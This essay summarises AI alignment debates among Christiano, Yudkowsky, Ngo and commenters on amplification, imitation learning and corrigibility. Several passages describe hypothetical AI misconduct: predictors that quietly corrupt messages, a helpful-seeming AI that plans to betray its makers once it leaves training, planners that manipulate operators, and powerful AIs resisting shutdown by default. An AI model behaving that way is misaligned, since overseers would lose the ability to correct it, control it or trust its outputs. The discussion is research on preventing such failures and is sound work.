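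Losing I.Q. points is indeed different from gaining bad intentions, and Yudkowsky's five-point example relies on the same distinction. But most of the dispute was over whether the condition in Christiano's "if" could be met. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to imitate even a rather dull person's thoughts for a day, accurately enough for the imitation to hold up as part of a strange bureaucracy, would already be powerful enough to slip things past its makers. They would have to isolate it completely or already have a way to align it, and he asked why, if they had one, they wouldn't simply use it on the powerful AI they wanted. Christiano planned to keep an overseer slightly ahead of the AI at every stage, so no single step would need a finished method for aligning a superintelligence. The plan would still need a first stage at which the AI is strong enough to imitate people but weak enough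 for people to oversee.

Some researchers think the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky supposed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner.

### How many human samples it would take

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested a way to get faithful predictions of people from AIs that nobody trusts. As Yudkowsky recalled it, engineers would train a million different predictors, enough for at least one to have faithful prediction as its only goal. They would look for questions on which the predictors disagreed, ask a real human those questions, and discard the predictors that did badly. Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors would make the system a million times slower.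 He also thought catching the unfaithful ones would take far too many human answers.

His calculation supposes a bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which a bad predictor tries to corrupt. The predictor gives each of those a one-in-a-million chance of being false, which produces about a thousand false messages every time the system runs.

The predictor's probabilities must add up to one, so it has to take that millionth from the messages a real person might send. When the engineers check one of these questions with a human, the bad predictor has given the human's actual answer slightly too little probability, by a factor of 0.999999. After $n$ checks, its odds relative to an honest predictor have changed by

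$$\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/10^6}.$$

A million checks therefore reduce the odds only by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. To reach 1000:1, the engineers need $10^6 \times \ln 1000$ checks, or about seven million. Even that isn't enough for a pool of a million predictors, because if they place biased bets, as people might on coin tosses, about a thousand will gain a 1000:1 advantage by luck. The engineers therefore need odds of about a million to one, which takes $10^6 \times \ln 10^6$ checks, or about fourteen million. Each check takes a person a day of thought, so the total is roughly 38,000 years.

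Yudkowsky was unsure whether fourteen million checks would deal with the whole pool or just one bad predictor. That depends on whether the bad predictors cheat on the same questions, since one human answer can count against every predictor that cheats on that question. If a million bad predictors each needed separate checks, the checking would take everyone on Earth about five years.

The engineers also have to find the right questions. Only one message in a million would be right (a billion out of a quadrillion), so random checks would nearly always miss them. The only way Yudkowsky could see to find them was to compare the predictors' complete tables of probabilities for every possible message. No physical computer could do this, because there are more than $10^{143}$ ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces. He said he might be missing a mathematical trick, and considered a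 generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from the real thing. He first dismissed this because people would have to trust the second network, then added five minutes later that it might work with fewer samples. He still did not think it would work for imperfect imitations.

Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He called this a tricky mathematical problem that worried him less than the others. He also said that he had offered the large pool only as one possible approach. A million predictors probably wouldn't be enough anyway, and he had since become pessimistic about even an efficient version that represents the pool implicitly in one system, so both men now expected the method to fail.

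### What later work did to the estimate

Christiano had posed the underlying problem himself. In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, he asked how a system that answers 100,000 questions a day could have as few bad days as possible when a human has time to answer only one of those questions. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* simplified this to a group of predictors of which one is good and the rest may be evil, and refined his idea of asking the human where the predictors disagree.

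In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that a cautious learner can keep dangerous events unlikely while asking for help less and less often. The learner keeps the most probable models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the learner takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 30%, and asks for help the remaining 10%. In a toy example about a travel agent, it made roughly 12,000 restaurant recommendations and asked for help about 487 times on average. It chose among half a million models, none designed to deceive it.

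Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the result on the Alignment Forum. Christiano worried that the number of questions would grow in inverse proportion to the probability that the learner first gave to the correct model, which might be minute. Kosoy sketched a way round this for a human who always answers the same question in the same way. Let $\delta$ be the least probability that the correct model could have at the start, and $\varepsilon$ the most that all the malign models could have together. The system answers by itself when the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or when no model disagrees, and otherwise it asks the human. While a lot of probability remains in play, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one model. The total is about

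$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is about seven questions followed by up to 10,000 more. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such a human. It also fits his 2018 guess, since each bad model uses up at most about one question.

Yudkowsky's bad predictor was different, however, because it slightly changed the odds of answers that vary by chance. For that case, Christiano expected the total number of questions to be about $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$. If there were a million bad models, each as probable as the correct one, that would be a trillion questions, or a million for each bad model. Christiano didn't prove this estimate, but it is much closer to Yudkowsky's fourteen million than to a constant.

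Christiano also thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case even the easier formula gives an impossible number, and he believed that Yudkowsky agreed. The mathematics was manageable in the simplest case, as Christiano had predicted, but its usefulness depends on how much more probable the malign models are than the correct one, which nobody knew.

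### What would have interested Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky called his arguments, taken together, "something like a crux", and he listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in capability amplification. He wrote $D$ for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows. A $D$-imitation is an imitation of a person with that much imperfection, and a $DD$-imitation is an equally imperfect imitation of a whole group of $D$-imitations. His conditions were:

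1. People can build AIs powerful enough to learn both kinds of imitation before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate.
3. $D$-imitations can together carry out a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The alignment of the parts has to make the whole aligned while they do it, and $DD$-imitations have to keep this property.
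4. People can either trust one such AI to imitate faithfully or get faithful imitation out of a group of AIs that they mostly don't trust.

Yudkowsky thought anyone who could trust a single AI in this way should use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. A group of untrusted AIs would have to work without impossible tables of probabilities, run about 20 times slower than an ordinary system rather than a million times slower, and need very few human samples. He imagined vetting 100 people as trustworthy, which he already considered a lot to ask. If the system needed fourteen million samples, each of those people would have to think for some 380 years.

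The alternative was to recruit millions of people, and Yudkowsky did not believe any government would run such a project well. But he didn't want the discussion to turn to governments, because that could make a technical disagreement look political. Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical. He thought needing a million people would not necessarily be fatal, because he had a different idea of what they would have to do. He was stricter than Yudkowsky about speed: he considered a scheme that ran even ten times slower almost totally doomed, so he would have rejected some schemes that met Yudkowsky's condition.

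The list is useful because someone can dispute one condition and accept the others. Its weakness is that Yudkowsky was assessing the plan as he understood it. Three of the four conditions concern the quality of imitation, and none refers by name to informed oversight, on which Christiano said his hopes depended. Informed oversight could fit only under the fourth condition, as a way of trusting a single AI, and Yudkowsky addressed that possibility in one parenthetical remark.

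Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's proposal could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. He said that no MIRI paper solved the problem either, and that having an idea that squarely addressed any part of it was already an unusual achievement. Christiano agreed that nobody claimed to have finished, and that the main question was which directions were most promising.

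### Christiano's counter-charge

In his overall comment, Christiano argued that the main difficulties with amplification would also afflict other approaches. Anyone who builds a powerful system, he argued, has to keep unwanted goal-seeking processes from arising inside it, and has to get a desired behavior X without an unwanted behavior Y. He did not think MIRI's own research, known as agent foundations, would make those problems qualitatively easier. That research included decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, how an agent can trust its successors, and how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Working on these topics looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expected such research to help a little, but thought people had not tried attacking the difficulties directly nearly enough to give up on that approach.

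He allowed that agent foundations might really help in one case, if developers planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether, but he considered that a very serious handicap. It wasn't obvious to him whether trying to beat Google to powerful AI without large-scale machine learning was more promising than trying to prove that P differs from NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

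The charge does not show that amplification works, since both programmes could fail for the same reasons. Yudkowsky's objections are still reasons to expect amplification to fail, but they favour MIRI's research only if that research would avoid the same difficulties, and the post contains no argument that it would. Christiano said he did not know exactly how hard Yudkowsky thought the problems were. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but he had no clear idea why.

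## The 2018 comment threads on HCH and corrigibility

While Yudkowsky was writing up his objections, Christiano used *Prize for probable problems* (2018) to offer at least $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. He most wanted critics to point out a problem, try the natural repairs and show that they all failed. They could assume very hostile conditions, because he wanted a method that would work even then.

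Christiano listed several obstacles that might make the approach fail, and two of them dominated the discussion that year. The first was that some important kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to split up safely. The second was that corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. People argued about both in the comments under the prize announcement, Yudkowsky's objections and Zhu's FAQ.

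### Scientists with a week or ten minutes each

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post was most sceptical of his third condition, that imitations of people could together carry out a pivotal act and stay aligned. The commenter's test problem was working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter argued that however people split this problem up, solving it would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, including the gradual build-up of new knowledge. If nobody in HCH has time for that, the reasoning has to happen in a larger machine in which the people are "human transistors". Nobody would know how to make that machine safe, so the people would either refuse to build it or risk a catastrophe.

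Christiano asked whether the commenter really believed that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He could imagine this for problems that need unusual creativity or concepts people handle by intuition, or if each person received fewer than 100 bits of information (about a dozen characters of text). But he couldn't see why it would be true of uploading a mind, where different people could examine different approaches, constraints and hypotheses.

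The commenter conceded that large teams of scientists working for a week each could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress, and do it safely, but doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do the same. The ten-minute scientists would work about 19 million years in total, compared with 1,900 for the week-long ones, so the objection is about the length of each turn, not the total amount of work. Suppose each newcomer needs two days to learn what the others have found. Someone with a week then has five days to add something, but someone with ten minutes can't catch up at all, so the knowledge has to be spread across people who don't understand it.

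Christiano replied that people could divide the knowledge too. One person might be responsible for constraint A on the world and another for constraint B, while others reason about the theory that satisfies both. He asked what a person can do with knowledge in their head that a group can't do with the same knowledge spread among its members. Yudkowsky had once suggested calculus as an example, but Christiano answered that nothing people can formalise could be one, because they can easily distribute the formal version. In his view, people using intuition just reach the same conclusions faster than they would through formal steps. The slowness of formal steps didn't worry him, since training never runs the whole tree.

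Another commenter thought some working knowledge can't be compressed enough to hand over. Work on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, is easy to hand over because a single table of numbers contains everything the next worker needs. A researcher doing creative science, however, keeps track of the current idea, earlier attempts and judgements about where to go next. A successor might spend a week digesting all this and then vanish, leaving the next person in the same position. The commenter added that methods whose progress can be recorded compactly are usually so simple that nobody worries about hidden goals inside them.

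Christiano agreed that it was an open question whether people could distribute such a record. His claim about formalisation seems right for a finished proof, which any number of people can check line by line. It is less convincing for the search that produced the proof, because the researcher may not know what to write down. As he acknowledged, relying on formalisation also brings back the safety problem, because people who only manipulate symbols may not be able to tell whether a theory merely predicts the world or contains a process with its own aims. He hoped they could, since a hostile process has to reason about how to subvert the system, and a group might be able to inspect that reasoning piece by piece.

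### Two billion years of thought

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* contains an argument that limited thinkers can eventually understand anything. Zhu supposed that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously hard result about whole numbers, in 2,000 years. He also supposed that someone 20 IQ points lower would need 100 years to make one year's progress. Someone with an IQ of 120, three steps down, would therefore need

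$$2{,}000\times100\times100\times100=2{,}000{,}000{,}000\text{ years}.$$

The exact total hardly matters, because if each step slowed the work by a factor of 1,000 instead, the answer would be two trillion years, which is still finite. But if the proof needs even one idea that the slower thinker would never have, the factor for that step is infinite. Zhu supported the figure of 2,000 years by saying that people with IQs below 180 made most mathematical progress. Those people had different talents and taught one another, so their achievements are weak evidence of what one person could do alone.

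The factor can't stay at 100 at every lower level of intelligence, either. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that most humans above some threshold are universal reasoners but chimpanzees are not, meaning that chimpanzees couldn't work out arbitrarily complex things however long they reflected. The calculation works only if an IQ of 120 is above the threshold, so it can't also be evidence that 120 is above it.

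The sum also describes one person thinking for two billion years. That is about 730 billion of Yudkowsky's one-day lives, and each person would have to learn enough from the earlier ones to add something.

Yudkowsky later wrote in the thread under the FAQ that someone with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. Zhu's assumptions are compatible with this. If his rate also holds one step further down the IQ scale, a thousand years of thought at IQ 100 equals about five weeks at IQ 140.

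### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Christiano awarded half the prize, $5,000, to Wei Dai. In *Prize for probable problems*, he described the winning entry as "some points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces". The pieces are small because the most cautious version of IDA shows each person very little at a time, in case a long message contains an argument that corrupts its reader.

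But people learned much of what they know from large pieces, and may be unable to use it on small ones. In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano credited Dai with a strict version of this problem, in which a skill exists only in the connections of someone's brain and can be used only by giving that brain the kind of input it learned from. For example, a translator may judge a whole sentence well without being able to explain her rules, and be of little use if she sees one word at a time. If noticing manipulation is a similar skill, people who see only small pieces can't teach it to a model.

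Christiano replied that amplification doesn't have to preserve what people have learned about the world, because the system can learn that again from data. It only requires that people who never learned the skill could still work out together how to use the data. This is a reasonable answer for translation but a weaker one for corrigibility. People can watch a system while it relearns a language, but they can't trust what it relearns unless it is already corrigible.

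The translation example also led to a dispute about what Christiano was promising. A commenter under the prize announcement argued that IDA could be aligned if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or could match the best systems if it didn't, but could not do both. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. He treated learning from humans whose behavior might be harmful as a separate problem, like learning from an alien message. He admitted that Ajeya Cotra's published summary of his plan was slightly misleading if learning from humans really does carry that risk.

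Creative insight raised the same difficulty. People often find a solution suddenly after months of thought and can't explain how they searched for it. Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because each extra binary digit in the answer doubles the number of candidates. Christiano proposed using a model distilled from small searches to guide larger ones, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does.

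The commenter replied with an example in which a model has learned from short problems that the first digit of the answer nearly always depends on the question in a simple way. This rule would halve the search on a longer problem, but the model can't state it. Another commenter suggested asking the model how likely each branch is to contain a solution and searching the most likely one first, which would use the rule without anyone having to state it. It was less clear how to handle other kinds of rules, such as a procedure for generating a list of good guesses.

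The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a group flexible enough to answer general questions can probably be made to run any program hidden in its input, even if no small piece of that input can corrupt the person who reads it. He compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program controls it by stringing together fragments it already contains. He also cited a point from William Saunders, another participant, that showing each person less may make it harder for the group to notice a dangerous input. The remaining $2,000 went to the commenter William_S for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic.

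Christiano said that the contest had clarified his thinking, and he kept working on the approach. None of the winning arguments proved it impossible, but Dai's and eric_langlois's both suggest that smaller pieces make each person harder to corrupt but may leave people knowing too little to do the work or to see what the whole group is doing.

### The forecast and its check

In a 2018 comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano wrote that there was a good chance people could learn, with moderate training, to break tasks such as designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without cheating by acting as human transistors. He was optimistic that there would be good demonstrations within about one to two years.

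He didn't expect anyone to demonstrate a hard task in full, because that would take too many people. One possibility was to use machine learning for much of the work on easier tasks. Another was to let ordinary people stand in for some of the steps, and to work out a step in full whenever a critic challenged it.

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Ought was already gathering data on how people break up tasks. Zhu expected this work, if it went well, to produce many public examples for others to learn from. One commenter under the prize announcement wanted Ought to include tasks that need creative insight. Such tasks would have been a much harder test than the toy problems Christiano and his colleagues published later that year.

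Another commenter suggested changing AlphaZero so that the part of the program that decides who has won depended on the player for much of its information, to see whether training became unstable. Normally that part has complete information about the board, makes no mistakes and needs no help from the player, whereas in IDA the human judging the AI relies on the AI for much of the information. The experiment would have tested how much the comparison with Go supports IDA, and it could have been run with the technology available in 2018.

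The demonstrations still hadn't appeared two years later, when someone returned to ask about them. Christiano said he was happy with progress on some easier questions, including a set of physics problems, but that it was much slower than he had hoped. He considered the physics problems easier than Hessian-free optimization, though he thought enough progress on them would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. He invited readers to check again after another year and to treat a lack of improvement as further evidence.

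The missed forecast counts against Christiano's optimism, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks can't be split, because slow research would have produced the same result. Christiano said his own updates were mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and that readers should update differently. Readers knew less about how well the research had gone, so they had more trouble telling a slow project from an impossible one.

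### Humans as assistants to aliens

A group that can do the work must also be willing to accept correction. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post had discussed a thought experiment about this with Christiano, in which humans try their hardest to be competent, corrigible assistants to some aliens and to avoid catastrophes. They discussed whether the aliens could train the humans well enough to give substantial help with a pivotal act. Christiano thought they could. The commenter had doubted it, because the humans might need to know a huge number of details about alien life to avoid doing terrible harm.

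The commenter had since become more hopeful. There don't seem to be many ways to destroy a civilisation, and humans could probably recognise them at least as well as the aliens could. The aliens would also run risks if they attempted the pivotal act alone. The commenter still worried that the humans might accidentally manipulate the aliens on a large scale.

This makes it more plausible that a willing assistant could know enough to be safe. But the example assumes the assistant is willing, and Yudkowsky doubted that training would make a very intelligent system willing.

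### Neutral training and anti-natural deference

Yudkowsky joined the thread under the FAQ to suggest where he and Christiano disagreed, though he first wanted to know how far Christiano endorsed Zhu's account. One disagreement was about gradient descent, which engineers can treat as neutral because it has no aims of its own. Yudkowsky thought they could no longer assume this of any process powerful enough to reproduce human-level thinking from examples labelled by people.

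Yudkowsky also expected such a process to produce "weird squiggles", places where a model departs from what its makers intended. In today's networks, they appear as adversarial examples, which look like ordinary inputs but cause a network to give the wrong answer. A powerful system produces unusual plans and inputs as it pursues its goals, so it is likely to run into its own squiggles. A first model in IDA that contained squiggles would be unfit to train the next one. Yudkowsky did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, or that anyone would get such a complicated recursive scheme working with only six months of extra effort.

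Christiano was less worried about ordinary errors, because engineers can add the unusual inputs that cause them to the training data and train again. He worried more about unrecoverable failures, such as a model choosing to dismantle the system meant to correct it. He hoped a model could avoid these by leaving a wide margin around anything irreversible, without having to match human judgement exactly. He felt that Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with this hope, and wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky had misunderstood it or was trying to convey some subtler intuition.

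Another commenter objected that nobody can treat avoiding catastrophe as a small, separate problem when using AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war. A vote among several models would remove independent mistakes, but the models might all make the same ones. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of agents that are each right 80% of the time. The majority of eleven such agents is right about 99% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

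The other disagreement was about deference. Yudkowsky still thought corrigibility probably has a simple core, but he called deference "anti-natural" because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. He compared a deferential AI to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and keeps acting on that belief even when this harms its interests. He thought such a mind could exist and might even have a fairly simple description, but that engineers would be very unlikely to get one by training a system on people's guesses about what would follow if 51 were prime. He also thought people who deferred to aliens that eat babies would probably stop as they became more intelligent and learned to rewrite their own minds.

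Christiano replied that Yudkowsky seemed mostly to be asking whether a system trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in a new one. Christiano wasn't relying on that. He needed a way to combine agents without introducing new incorrigible optimization, and he needed a model to be able to behave corrigibly on every input without being much larger. He agreed that the whole problem might lie in combining agents safely, since any way to do that could probably also produce a safe but very inefficient AI without amplification. His best guess was that half of their disagreement was about this and the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could achieve a worst-case guarantee.

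A later commenter noticed that Yudkowsky's alien example combines two claims. Adults with settled values probably wouldn't want to defer to strange aliens, but that doesn't show that people the aliens had trained since childhood would also refuse.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's own post argued about a similar example from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, yet humans don't explicitly aim to do so. One commenter, evidently Christiano, replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent this, whereas engineers could deliberately train an AI in situations where the intended goal and other possible goals call for different actions, and could use an overseer almost as intelligent as the AI. He compared training for corrigibility to breeding an animal for docility, and thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed docile superhumans. But animal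 breeders have always been more intelligent than their animals, so we can learn little from their success about the case that worried Yudkowsky.

Another commenter imagined an AI that devotes 99% of its thinking to being helpful and 1% to working out whether it is still in training, so that it can betray its makers once training ends. Christiano accepted that the broad basin of attraction around corrigibility would not prevent this, because a planned betrayal is a sudden change rather than a small error. He hoped testers could catch it if they had advantages that the AI's real circumstances would not provide, such as being able to set the model's internal state directly or look for inputs that merely make it think something suspicious.

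The commenters were debating corrigibility without a precise definition of it. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out what humans value. In reply, Christiano agreed that if there was a useful concept like corrigibility, nobody had pinned it down yet. He also knew of no training method that he believed would ensure corrigibility.

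Researchers have since made some progress on the definition. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance. The method involves asking an AI to predict its reward on the assumption that it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up. If it works as claimed, corrigible goals are not especially rare or inefficient. But Yudkowsky had already allowed that a simple corrigible mind might exist, and a well-defined goal doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will produce a mind that has it. MIRI still maintains, in the later text *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, that an AI with almost any goal will try to avoid being shut down.

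### Whether the induction needs a third guarantee

IDA depends on the inductive claim that if one model is safe, the next one must be safe too. In the discussion of *Problems with amplification/distillation*, a critic called the process a random walk through possible minds and saw no reason to expect it to end somewhere good. Christiano's plan was to prevent this by guaranteeing that each model performs well on average and that no model ever actively works against correction.

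A commenter under the FAQ argued that these two guarantees weren't enough. The amplified version of the current model $A$, $\text{Amplify}(A)$, supervises the training of the next model and has to notice if that model becomes incorrigible. A supervisor that performs well on average can still miss rare cases. Its own corrigibility doesn't help either, because an honest supervisor can still fail to recognise dishonesty in someone else. The commenter therefore proposed a third guarantee, that the supervisor can detect any incorrigibility in the models that training might produce, and any failure in those models of this same ability to detect it.

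Christiano thought good average performance could provide this. He would ask the supervisor to find an input on which the next model behaves badly. The commenter replied that the supervisor might do this well for every possible model except the actual one. Christiano answered that about half of the supervisor's tasks would be to check the actual model, so it couldn't keep failing at those and still do well on average.

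He had in mind a limit on regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than the best model it could have learned. Suppose the best model makes no mistakes and the supervisor's total regret over $T$ checks is at most $R$. If each mistake costs 1, then

$$\frac{\text{number of mistakes}}{T}\le\frac{R}{T}.$$

With $R$ at 1,000 and a million checks, at most 1,000 checks, or 0.1%, go wrong. This limit holds whatever order the tasks come in, but all 1,000 mistakes could happen in a row. When the commenter pointed this out, Christiano replied that engineers could run the check 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of the training.

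This is a good answer as long as the model stays in the laboratory and the supervisor can find its faults at all. Christiano acknowledged that if no supervisor could do that, the plan would fail anyway. The commenter also asked what would happen after release, when new circumstances might cause mistakes that hadn't occurred in training, faster than humans could correct them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine-learning system, but he was fairly optimistic that the models could learn enough from humans beforehand to cope. If amplification works at all, he gave better than even odds that people's part in it could shrink to answering very small questions or disappear. If people answered only very small questions, the plan would face the problem that had won Dai the prize.

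## The 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty

The 2018 threads were about one proposal, but in September 2021 Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why alignment should be so hard under any proposal. MIRI set up private Discord channels for them, and Soares moderated while other researchers watched and occasionally commented. Ngo and Yudkowsky typed to each other in real time on 5 and 8 September and held a third session later that month. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, and Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's wording phrase by phrase.

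Between November 2021 and early 2022, MIRI published the logs in a series that also included conversations with Christiano, Shah and others. The editors fixed typos, reworded a few confusing sentences and moved some messages so that answers followed questions. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who didn't want to be cited. A public question session closed the series. Readers could see where Ngo, a careful outsider, misstated Yudkowsky's view and how Yudkowsky corrected him.

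In a preface added in November, Yudkowsky complained that he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck while Ngo had arrived with questions, so in the early parts Yudkowsky seems to avoid the questions. He also asked people not to summarize the dialogue by naming his "main" idea or "key" point, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo and would have made other arguments to someone with other doubts. In earlier years, he wrote, he had spent his time arguing that superintelligence was possible at all. The case he made to Ngo may therefore not be the one he would choose to make first.

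### From the pivotal act to dangerous plans

Yudkowsky began with what would happen after someone first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think about as wide a range of subjects as people can. In his best case, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. They could choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroyed the world, but the technology would spread to people who chose differently. To stop them from destroying the world, one of the first groups would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act". He argued that people could not perform such an act without AI; otherwise, they could do it now. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He used this example only to show how much power was needed, and had in mind a different act that he thought would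 be easier to align.

The next step in the argument is that an AI this powerful would need consequentialist cognition, meaning thinking that searches for actions that bring about a chosen outcome. (This is different from the ethical theory called consequentialism.) If $f(a)$ is the result of an action $a$, and $U$ scores results, the search looks for an $a$ that makes $U(f(a))$ high. The system doesn't have to represent $U$ anywhere. Yudkowsky thought that a cat catches mice mostly without imagining plans. Each success or failure slightly adjusts many parts of its brain, and together those adjustments lead the cat to the mouse from many starting positions, even though someone who inspected its neurons one at a time would find no search.

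Soares explained in his notes why good plans have this structure. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange and gains nothing. A plan that works has to avoid undermining itself in this way across thousands of steps, and to correct its course when something unexpected happens. He compared it to a laser, in which all the light travels in step. The mathematics implies that an effective plan is aimed at some outcome, but doesn't determine which one.

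Yudkowsky also expected the ability to plan well in one area to carry over to others. Natural selection favored people who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. Engineers might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could hardly make it good at driving red ones without also making it able to drive blue ones.

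The danger arises because most obstacles to a plan look alike to the planner. A plan that can survive accidents and opposition will, by default, also survive the operators' attempts to switch the AI off. Soares compared a shutdown to fog that scatters the laser, and a change of goal to a mirror that redirects it. People want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except those two. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy for why he thinks corrigibility runs against the nature of a powerful planner.

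Yudkowsky kept insisting on the words "by default". He said people could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he doubted anyone would learn how to do such things in time and without a failed attempt that killed everyone. When Ngo's summary stated that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected twice to "will", until Ngo added "on our current trajectory". Soares thought "can't" was fair shorthand for Yudkowsky's view in a summary, but that the difference mattered to anyone who accepted the rest of the argument, because only the qualified version leaves a reason to keep working.

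### Ngo's alternatives

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but he doubted that people would have to do it alone. He expected AI to become far better than humans at understanding the world before it became far better at seeking power, which might leave time for AI to do alignment research. He argued that human intelligence and ambition arose together for reasons that need not apply to machines. People evolved in bodies that had to survive, in groups that rewarded power, and each generation had to relearn nearly everything because genes carry so little knowledge. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could reason about many things but hardly pursued goals.

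Ngo and Yudkowsky tested this on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that a system might prove theorems at a superhuman level using a huge store of shallow patterns and a lot of search. He said he would drop everything else to work on a machine-checkable proof if one could save the world. But he thought science was more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences. He considered alignment research even worse than designing nanomachines, because the AI would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

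Ngo replied that these abilities come in degrees. An AI trained on experiments that last hours or days might understand the data very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible but insufficient precaution. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), could use about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold increase.

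Yudkowsky usually responded by asking what the weakened AI would be for, since a rock is perfectly safe but can't perform a pivotal act. He thought the best version of Ngo's hope concerned nanotechnology. If designing nanomachines posed no new kind of problem beyond predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did, then a successor to AlphaFold might design them just as safely. He called this a possible crux for himself, but he expected that designing nanomachines would pose a new kind of problem. Both men used GPT-3 as evidence. Ngo emphasised how much it could do without having goals, while Yudkowsky emphasised how shallow its patterns were and doubted that adding more such patterns would lead to AGI.

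#### Plans that the AI doesn't carry out

Ngo then imagined an AI that only writes plans. Given a situation and a goal, it describes how to achieve the goal, and people decide whether to carry out the plan. He distinguished a system that reasons about consequences from one that also chooses what to write based on the effects its words will have.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but he thought training might not produce it, because engineers who reward plans that humans approve may get an AI that searches for whatever makes humans approve. Even an honest planner for imaginary situations would be only "one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous agent, since someone could give it the real situation as input. He also thought it made no difference whether a superintelligence sent its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a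 person retyped them into an email.

Ngo asked whether training could at least make an AI spend 99% of its thought on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought. When Ngo suggested short, high-level plans, Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world. That plan is safe but useless because no difficult thinking went into it.

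This answer is a strong objection to the idea that having a human read a plan makes it safe, because nobody can check a plan they don't understand, but it is a weaker objection to Ngo's more modest claim that such measures raise the level of intelligence at which things go wrong.

#### Constraints, and goals about the plan

Ngo also asked why an AI's search couldn't have blind spots or rules it won't break. In the first session he had suggested that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as making paperclips. He thought training on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might make obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but which he considered a good starting point.

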